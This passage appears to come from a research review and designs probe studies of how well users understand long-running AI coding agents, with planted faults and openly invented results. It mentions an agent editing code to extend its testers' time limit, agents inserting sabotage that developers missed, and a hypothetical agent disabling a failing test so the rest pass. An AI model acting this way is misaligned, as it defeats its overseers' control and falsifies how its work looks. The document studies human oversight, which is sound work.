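This study did not measure awareness during a run either, because the agent had already stopped. Participants imagined that they had requested the task and come back to it, then answered one yes-or-no question about the result and explained their answer. They could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Someone who did the task could judge the result correctly without knowing what the agent had done, and no one needed to know what it would do next.

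### A validation experiment with planted faults

A researcher can test whether probe scores predict timely correction by planting a fault in an agent's run, measuring users' awareness, and seeing who fixes the fault in time. The fault has to be harmless, so the payment code runs in a copy of the shop with invented customers and a simulated payment service.

Every user should see the same fault and be able to correct it, which a recording alone would not allow. The researcher can record one run up to a checkpoint just after the fault, show every user that recording, and have a live agent continue from the checkpoint. For example, the agent might start routing its test refunds through what appears to be the live account, with the first batch due to go out 25 minutes later. A user corrects the fault by stopping the agent, telling it to switch back, or removing its access before that batch goes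 out.

Before the main study, researchers should tell a few people that there is a fault and ask them to find it using the display. If these people can't find it, missing it in the main study isn't evidence that a user lacked awareness.

A question about which account the agent is using would reveal the fault, so the researcher asks it only after the deadline. At the check-in before the deadline, the researcher can ask about other states, such as progress, testing and assumptions, and use that score to predict who corrects the fault. The account question helps separate people who never noticed the fault from people who noticed but didn't correct it, though its wording will remind some people of what they saw.

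Each user should get only one fault, in one of several runs. People may be more alert just after seeing an agent fail, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with planted coding defects. The other runs show how often a user stops an agent that is working correctly, which matters because someone who stops every agent will correct every fault. Another group should do the same tasks without probes, to check whether the probes change users' behaviour.

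The experiment would have to be larger than most in this field. The number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* is about

((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3,

or 114 users if *r* is 0.26. Suppose the researcher recruits 120 and splits them into the higher-scoring and lower-scoring half. They also take a short test of payment programming beforehand. The results below are invented.

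| | Higher probe scores | Lower probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 36 of 60 corrected in time (60%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Did well on the programming test | 28 of 40 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Did poorly on the programming test | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The first row corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, close to the average in the reviews, and the gap of 25 percentage points would matter in practice. But skilled users were more likely both to answer the probes and to fix the fault. When users of similar skill are compared, the gap is 5 points in one skill group and 20 in the other, about half as large on average. The researcher could make the same comparison for trust by asking users before the run how much they rely on agents.

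If users with higher probe scores correct more faults, but the difference disappears after controlling for programming skill, the probes add nothing to a five-minute programming test. If the difference remains, awareness still may not be the cause, since conscientious people may both follow a run closely and fix what they find. Researchers can test this by randomly giving half of the users a display that lists recent changes. If the display raises both probe scores and the share of faults users correct, that is much stronger evidence that awareness helps users correct faults.

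### Informed users who still cannot oversee the agent

A user can know exactly what an agent is doing and still be unable to intervene. Lou and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a person and an agent can have shared awareness, meaning compatible pictures of the task, even when the person has lost substantial oversight. They reason that agreement may not last because the agent revises its plan, and that a fluent explanation can persuade the user without much evidence.

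Good probes can detect both problems if the researcher asks again after the plan changes and checks the answers against the environment. A user who answers every question correctly poses a more serious problem.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Probes mostly measure what users learn from observation, and perhaps some of their knowledge of what the system can do.

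Control can fail even when the user has set a clear limit. Passi and Singh describe how The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend the time limit its testers had set when its experiments exceeded it. A user who noticed this would have been well informed, but the limit would have worked only if the agent had been unable to change it.

There is some evidence that, in ordinary use, people can be aware of what an agent is doing without controlling it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the two participants who noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington asked for residents' prices, but the system did not fulfil both requests. Another participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". The developers who used *ParallelPilot* said they were much better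 at noticing when an agent needed their help, but their ratings of their own interventions hardly changed. A developer who knows that an agent is stuck may still not know how to fix the approach that got it stuck.

*ParallelPilot* also cites a study of more than 100 developers who worked with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. When the software displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code. This is weaker evidence than it seems that users accept malicious code even when they are aware of it, because some of them said they had not dwelt on the alerts. Many may not have understood the warnings.

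A high probe score could be used against users. Passi and Singh worry that people who supervise agents will be blamed for failures they could not prevent. A company could point to a user's score of 90% as proof that the user was in charge, even if the user had no permission to revoke the agent's access.

Adding one more group to the planted-fault experiment would let the researcher separate knowing about a fault from being able to correct it. When the fault occurs, the software tells users in this group exactly what the agent has done and when the refunds will go out. Suppose 45 of these 60 users correct the fault in time, compared with 57 of the 120 who had to notice it themselves. A perfect display would then raise timely correction from 48% to about 75%. The researcher should find out why the other 15 failed even though they knew everything they needed to know. Some may not have had permission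 to remove the agent's access, some may have typed an instruction that the agent did not follow, and some may have decided that a few test refunds were not worth the trouble.

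## A probe study of a four-hour coding task, step by step

A researcher running a probe study has to settle many details, from the wording of each question to the participants' pay. The design below covers these details for one task. The shop, the participants and all their scores are invented.

### The run and its check-ins

A developer asks an agent to replace a web shop's payment library and goes back to other work. The run takes 240 minutes, which is long but realistic. In *Atlas*, 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily reported runs from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours.

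| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the instruction and leaves. The agent writes a plan. |
| 45 | First check-in. Card payments run on the new library. |
| 70 | The agent adds a package that rounds currency amounts. |
| 95 | Bank transfers run on the new library. |
| 110 | The test for partial refunds fails, and the agent disables it. All remaining tests pass. |
| 125 | The agent deletes the old gift card code and starts on the new code. |
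| 130 | Second check-in. |
| 150 | Gift cards run on the new library. |
| 160 | The agent changes the database table that stores refunds, which the accounting export also reads. |
| 205 | Invoices run on the new library. |
| 240 | The agent reports that it has finished. Third check-in. |

The developer could remove the package in a few minutes. Restoring the test takes one line of code, but only someone who knows the agent disabled it would do so. The table change is the hardest to undo, because by minute 240 the shop may have been saving refunds in the new format for 80 minutes. At minute 130 the developer can still restore the test and prevent the table change, so that check-in should include the most questions.

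The researcher records this run once, on a copy of the shop, and plays it to every participant in real time. If a participant intervenes, a live agent continues from a checkpoint, and the software fills in the same question templates using the new run's saved state.

### Six probes at minute 130

When the participant returns, the software keeps the agent's window covered and displays six questions with four options each. The last column gives the answer that was correct at the first check-in.

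| Level | Probe | Correct answer | Record that settles it | Answer at minute 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which payment methods run on the new library? | Cards and bank transfers | Trial payments in a saved copy of the shop | Cards only |
| 1 | Besides the payment library, which package has the agent added? | One that rounds currency amounts | The shop's package lists from minutes 0 and 130 | None |
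| 2 | Which of these could break without making a test fail? | Partial refunds | Test results after the researcher breaks each function in a copy | None of these |
| 2 | If someone released the code now, what would happen to a gift card payment? | It would fail | A trial gift card payment in the saved copy | It would go through on the old library |
| 3 | If nobody steps in, what will the agent change next outside the payment folder? | The refunds table | Ten repeats from a checkpoint at minute 130 | The refunds table |
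| 3 | What will happen when the agent tries to put the code on the live shop? | It will have to wait for approval | The permission settings | It will have to wait for approval |

The third probe needs a small experiment because a disabled test produces no error message. In a copy of the code, the researcher breaks card payments, full refunds and partial refunds one at a time, running the tests after each change. The tests miss only the broken partial refunds.

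For the fifth probe, the researcher decides beforehand to keep the question only if at least eight of the ten repeats agree. In nine of them, the agent changes the refunds table first. The agent's plan already listed this change at minute 45, so a participant who remembers the plan can answer correctly.

Each correct answer earns one point. Participants must choose an option, guessing if unsure, and then rate their confidence from 1 to 7. After the correction for guessing, each correct answer adds about 22 percentage points to the score.

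Other studies ask more questions. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), participants did a simulated exercise that included managing pumps and fuel tanks. After each trial they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, which the software drew at random from a bank of 91. Yes-or-no questions are easier to write than four-option questions but also easier to guess. For someone who knows 60% of the answers, the standard error after correcting for guessing is about 19 points with 18 yes-or-no questions and about 25 points with six four-option questions. The longer set reduces the error by only about six points, so a participant who has only a few minutes should get the four-option questions.

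### One participant's scores

One participant returns at minute 130 and gets the first, fifth and sixth questions right. The participant then looks at the display for a minute, answers six new questions, looks for another minute and answers six more. The new questions have the same mix of levels but cover different facts.

| Looking time so far | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None (awareness on return) | 3 of 6 | 33% |
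| 1 minute | 4 of 6 | 56% |
| 2 minutes (score after looking) | 5 of 6 | 78% |

The researcher set a target of 70% in advance. The participant passes it between the first and second minute, so by linear interpolation the recovery time is

1 + (70 − 56) / (78 − 56) ≈ 1.6 minutes.

**Awareness on return.** The participant got three of the six questions right, or 33% after correction. Someone who remembered everything from minute 45 and answered from memory would have got two right, or 11%. The participant did better presumably by working out that the agent must have finished bank transfers by then. All three wrong answers had been correct at minute 45, so the score mostly reflects the 80-minute absence, and there is no sign that the participant misunderstood the work. The score is weak evidence about the display, which the participant had not seen since the first check-in.

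**Score after looking.** The 78% depends much more on the display. The participant's one wrong answer after two minutes was about how the new code rounds amounts in yen, which has no smaller unit. The researcher can check the log of opened pages to see why. If the display mentions rounding only at the bottom of a long page that the participant never reached, the display probably caused the error. If it states the rule on the first screen and most other participants got the question right, the participant probably overlooked the rule.

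**Recovery time** is the least certain of the three numbers. With one more wrong answer in the last set, the score after two minutes would have been 56%, and the participant would not have reached the target. The participant had also just answered questions about the run, so they were probably looking more carefully than usual. A recovery time for one person is useful mainly for testing the procedure.

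### Comparing two displays with 24 participants

Suppose the old display lists the agent's messages and commands in order. The new display opens with a language model's summary of what has changed since the user last looked.

Some users may distrust the summary. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred to see evidence of what the agent had done. The researcher should therefore ask some questions on which the summary is wrong or incomplete. At minute 130, for example, the summary might be correct that all tests pass but leave out the disabled test.

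Each participant supervises two runs on different days, one with each display. In the second run, the agent replaces the shop's search function, and different things go wrong.

| Group (six people each) | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment run, old display | Search run, new display |
| 2 | Payment run, new display | Search run, old display |
| 3 | Search run, old display | Payment run, new display |
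| 4 | Search run, new display | Payment run, old display |

Half of the participants start with each display, and half with each run. Each display appears equally often with each run, so an easier run cannot favour one display. The two runs should still be about equally difficult. For *ParallelPilot*, two developers outside the study tried both coding projects beforehand to check this.

Participants do their own work between check-ins. At minute 45 they look at the display but answer no questions, so that the first questions don't change what they look for. At minutes 130 and 240 they answer six questions when they return, look at the display for two minutes, and answer six more. Half of each group gets the two sets in the opposite order. Each run has 24 questions, similar to the number in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025),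 where participants could earn up to 30 points per trial by answering three questions about each vehicle at five moments.

The study cannot measure recovery time well. If eight people looked at a display for one minute, eight for two and eight for four, each average would have a standard error of about 11 points. A better design would give everyone two minutes with the display and compare their scores afterward.

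**Expected error.** Each participant answers 12 questions after looking with each display. If about 70% of the answers are right, chance alone gives the difference between one person's two scores a standard deviation of 25 points after correction. Suppose the displays also suit different people differently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of

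√(25² + 10²) / √24 ≈ 5.5 points,

and the 95% interval extends about 11 points to either side. If instead 12 people used only the old display and 12 only the new one, differences in skill would raise the standard error to about 10 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points. If both displays scored the same, it would rule out an advantage of more than about 11 points for either one, but a smaller advantage would still be possible.

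Some displays may do better than that. Yan and colleagues compared an interactive map of an agent's run with the agent's ordinary terminal display, using 20 participants and ten recorded excerpts. Each participant answered one multiple-choice question per excerpt, five with each display. With the map, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question. With the terminal, they got 76% right and took 100 seconds. However, the display stayed open while they answered, and the team that built the map also wrote the questions. In the invented study, someone who worked on neither display should write the questions.

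Participants also need practice with both displays. Zhao and colleagues gave people five minutes to explore each interface, which seems sensible. They also told people where to find the relevant information, which suited a test of looking things up. Doing that here would spoil the study, because the new display is supposed to help returning users work out where to look.

**Carry-over.** A participant who learns on the first day that the agent disabled a test may look for disabled tests on the second. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Balancing the order of the displays stops this from favouring either one, but the researcher should also withhold all results until the second day is over. Comparing the displays on first-day scores alone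 gives a rough check, though with 12 people per display it will detect only large differences.

In the same experiment, the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. These samples are small, but it would still be wise to spread experienced programmers evenly over the four groups.

**Analysis.** The display's effect may depend on the level of awareness. Qu and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model and found that augmented reality glasses helped people perceive the robot's state, but that this advantage largely disappeared for questions about what the robot would do next. Their model also allowed for differences between the three moments at which they asked questions, but three were too few to estimate those differences. With 48 questions over two runs, the researcher can allow for some being harder than others. However, only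 12 people answer each question with each display, six of them after looking. This is far fewer than the 30 people Endsley found adequate, so the researcher should not draw conclusions from single questions.

### Results that would count against the new display

Before collecting data, the researcher writes down two results that would count against the new display even if its overall score were higher. The first is a lower score on the four questions per run, of the 12 asked after looking, on which the summary is wrong or incomplete. The second is an increase in wrong answers that participants give with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. The researcher includes the second because, in the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display made people surer of wrong results without helping them find more errors.

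Suppose the study gives these results, with percentages corrected for guessing:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness on return | 118 of 288 (21%) | 121 of 288 (23%) |
| Score after looking, all questions | 180 of 288 (50%) | 206 of 288 (62%) |
| Questions the summary covers correctly | 121 of 192 (51%) | 165 of 192 (81%) |
| Questions where the summary is wrong or incomplete | 59 of 96 (49%) | 41 of 96 (24%) |
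| Confident wrong answers after looking | 22 of 108 wrong answers | 35 of 82 wrong answers |

The new display raises the overall score by 12 points, and the interval of roughly 1 to 23 points just excludes zero. But where the summary is wrong or incomplete, participants score 25 points lower with the new display (give or take 20), and they are more often confident in their wrong answers. They probably believed the summary and stopped looking. The overall score alone is therefore not enough to recommend the display.

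The new display therefore fails on both counts. The company might reasonably keep the idea but have the summary list every disabled test and database change directly from the records, then test the display again. Users' scores when they return are nearly the same for both displays, as expected after long absences.

### A cheaper version with a recorded run

The full study takes each participant about nine hours over two days. The shorter version replays the same recordings in compressed time. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones indoors and underground, describes a precedent, a test in which participants watch a video that pauses occasionally for SAGAT questions.

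The researcher plays the three five-minute check-ins at normal speed and compresses the rest of the run into 30 minutes, so the 80 minutes before the second check-in become about ten. With the questions, each run takes about 50 minutes, so both runs fit into a two-hour session with an introduction and some practice.

In the full study, researchers can see whether someone who learns at minute 130 that the agent is about to change the refunds table actually stops it, whereas participants in the replay can only say that they would. Awareness on return also means much less in the replay because participants are away so briefly. Comparing the two displays on scores after looking is probably still valid, since both lose the same realism, although participants who have had little time to forget may have less need for a list of changes.

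Running the replay first would make sense. If the new display does badly there, as in the invented results, the researcher can skip the longer study. If it does well, the longer study can test whether the advantage holds after real absences.

### The same design for booking travel

If the agent is booking a flight and a hotel, the critical moment is the payment, so the main check-in should come shortly before it instead of at a fixed minute. Good probes would cover which dates the agent has treated as flexible, whether the fare is refundable, and whether the agent can pay without approval. The answers can be checked against saved copies of each page, the traveller's accounts with the airline and the hotel, and the payment settings. Because prices and seats keep changing, the questions should be about what the agent has chosen, and a replay needs working copies of the websites. Participants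 may also know more on return than their last check-in would suggest, because some users of such agents occasionally switch windows to see how the work is going. The display in *Sidekick* uses green for smooth progress, yellow for minor errors, orange for accumulating problems and red when the agent is stuck and has paused for the user. The display might be green even though the agent has picked a fare that the traveller cannot cancel.

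### Costs, consent and planted faults

The 16 developers in the *ParallelPilot* study each received US$50 for 80 minutes, or $37.50 an hour. At that rate, 24 participants would cost about $8,100 for the full study and $1,800 for the replay. The researcher also needs spare participants. Dissanayake and colleagues recruited 44 people but got usable data from 36, because six were in a pilot group and two had incomplete sessions.

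The answer key also takes a lot of work. The two runs need 48 questions, and checking them takes 32 hours if two people each spend 20 minutes on every question. The ten repeats for a question like the fifth one above take about six hours of agent time, because each has to run past the table change at minute 160.

**Interruptions.** *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) lists high intrusion on the task as a disadvantage of freeze probes. The intrusion is smaller here because the questions come when participants have already stopped their own work to look at the agent. At 12 seconds each, the questions take about five minutes of a four-hour run. Participants should still be able to postpone a set of questions without losing pay.

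A flat payment is also better than a reward for each correct answer, which the participants in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* received. Rewards encourage people to take the questions seriously, but in this coding study they would also lead them to check on the agent more often than usual.

**Recording people's work.** Participants work on their own projects during the absences, so a recording of the whole screen could capture private messages or an employer's code. Colleagues whose messages appear have not agreed to take part. The researcher needs to record only the agent's window, the times it was visible, and the answers. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded full screens, keystrokes, gaze and physiological signals. Participants who fixed a silent defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but heart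 and breathing measures did not distinguish the two groups, and gaze was not a reliable guide. These results give a researcher little reason to collect body data for a probe study.

The scores are also sensitive, because they can show how little someone knew about work they were responsible for. Many studies of agent displays recruit employees of a single company, whose managers might like to see the results. The consent form should promise that no employer will receive individual scores, and the researcher should store names separately from answers. Students who take part for course credit, as in the study by Balepur and colleagues, need similar protection and should have another way to earn the credit.

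If the recorded agent does not disable a test or change a table on its own, the researcher has to stage these events. They are harmless to everyone else because they happen in a copy of the shop. But participants may feel foolish when they learn that they missed a planted fault, and some may lose trust in an agent they use at work.

If the researcher announces the faults in advance, participants will look for them. A reasonable compromise is to say in the consent form that the agent may make mistakes, that some may be deliberate, and that the researcher will explain everything after the second day. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. The explanation should include how many others missed the same fault, and the researcher should delete the altered code so that nobody reuses it in a real shop.
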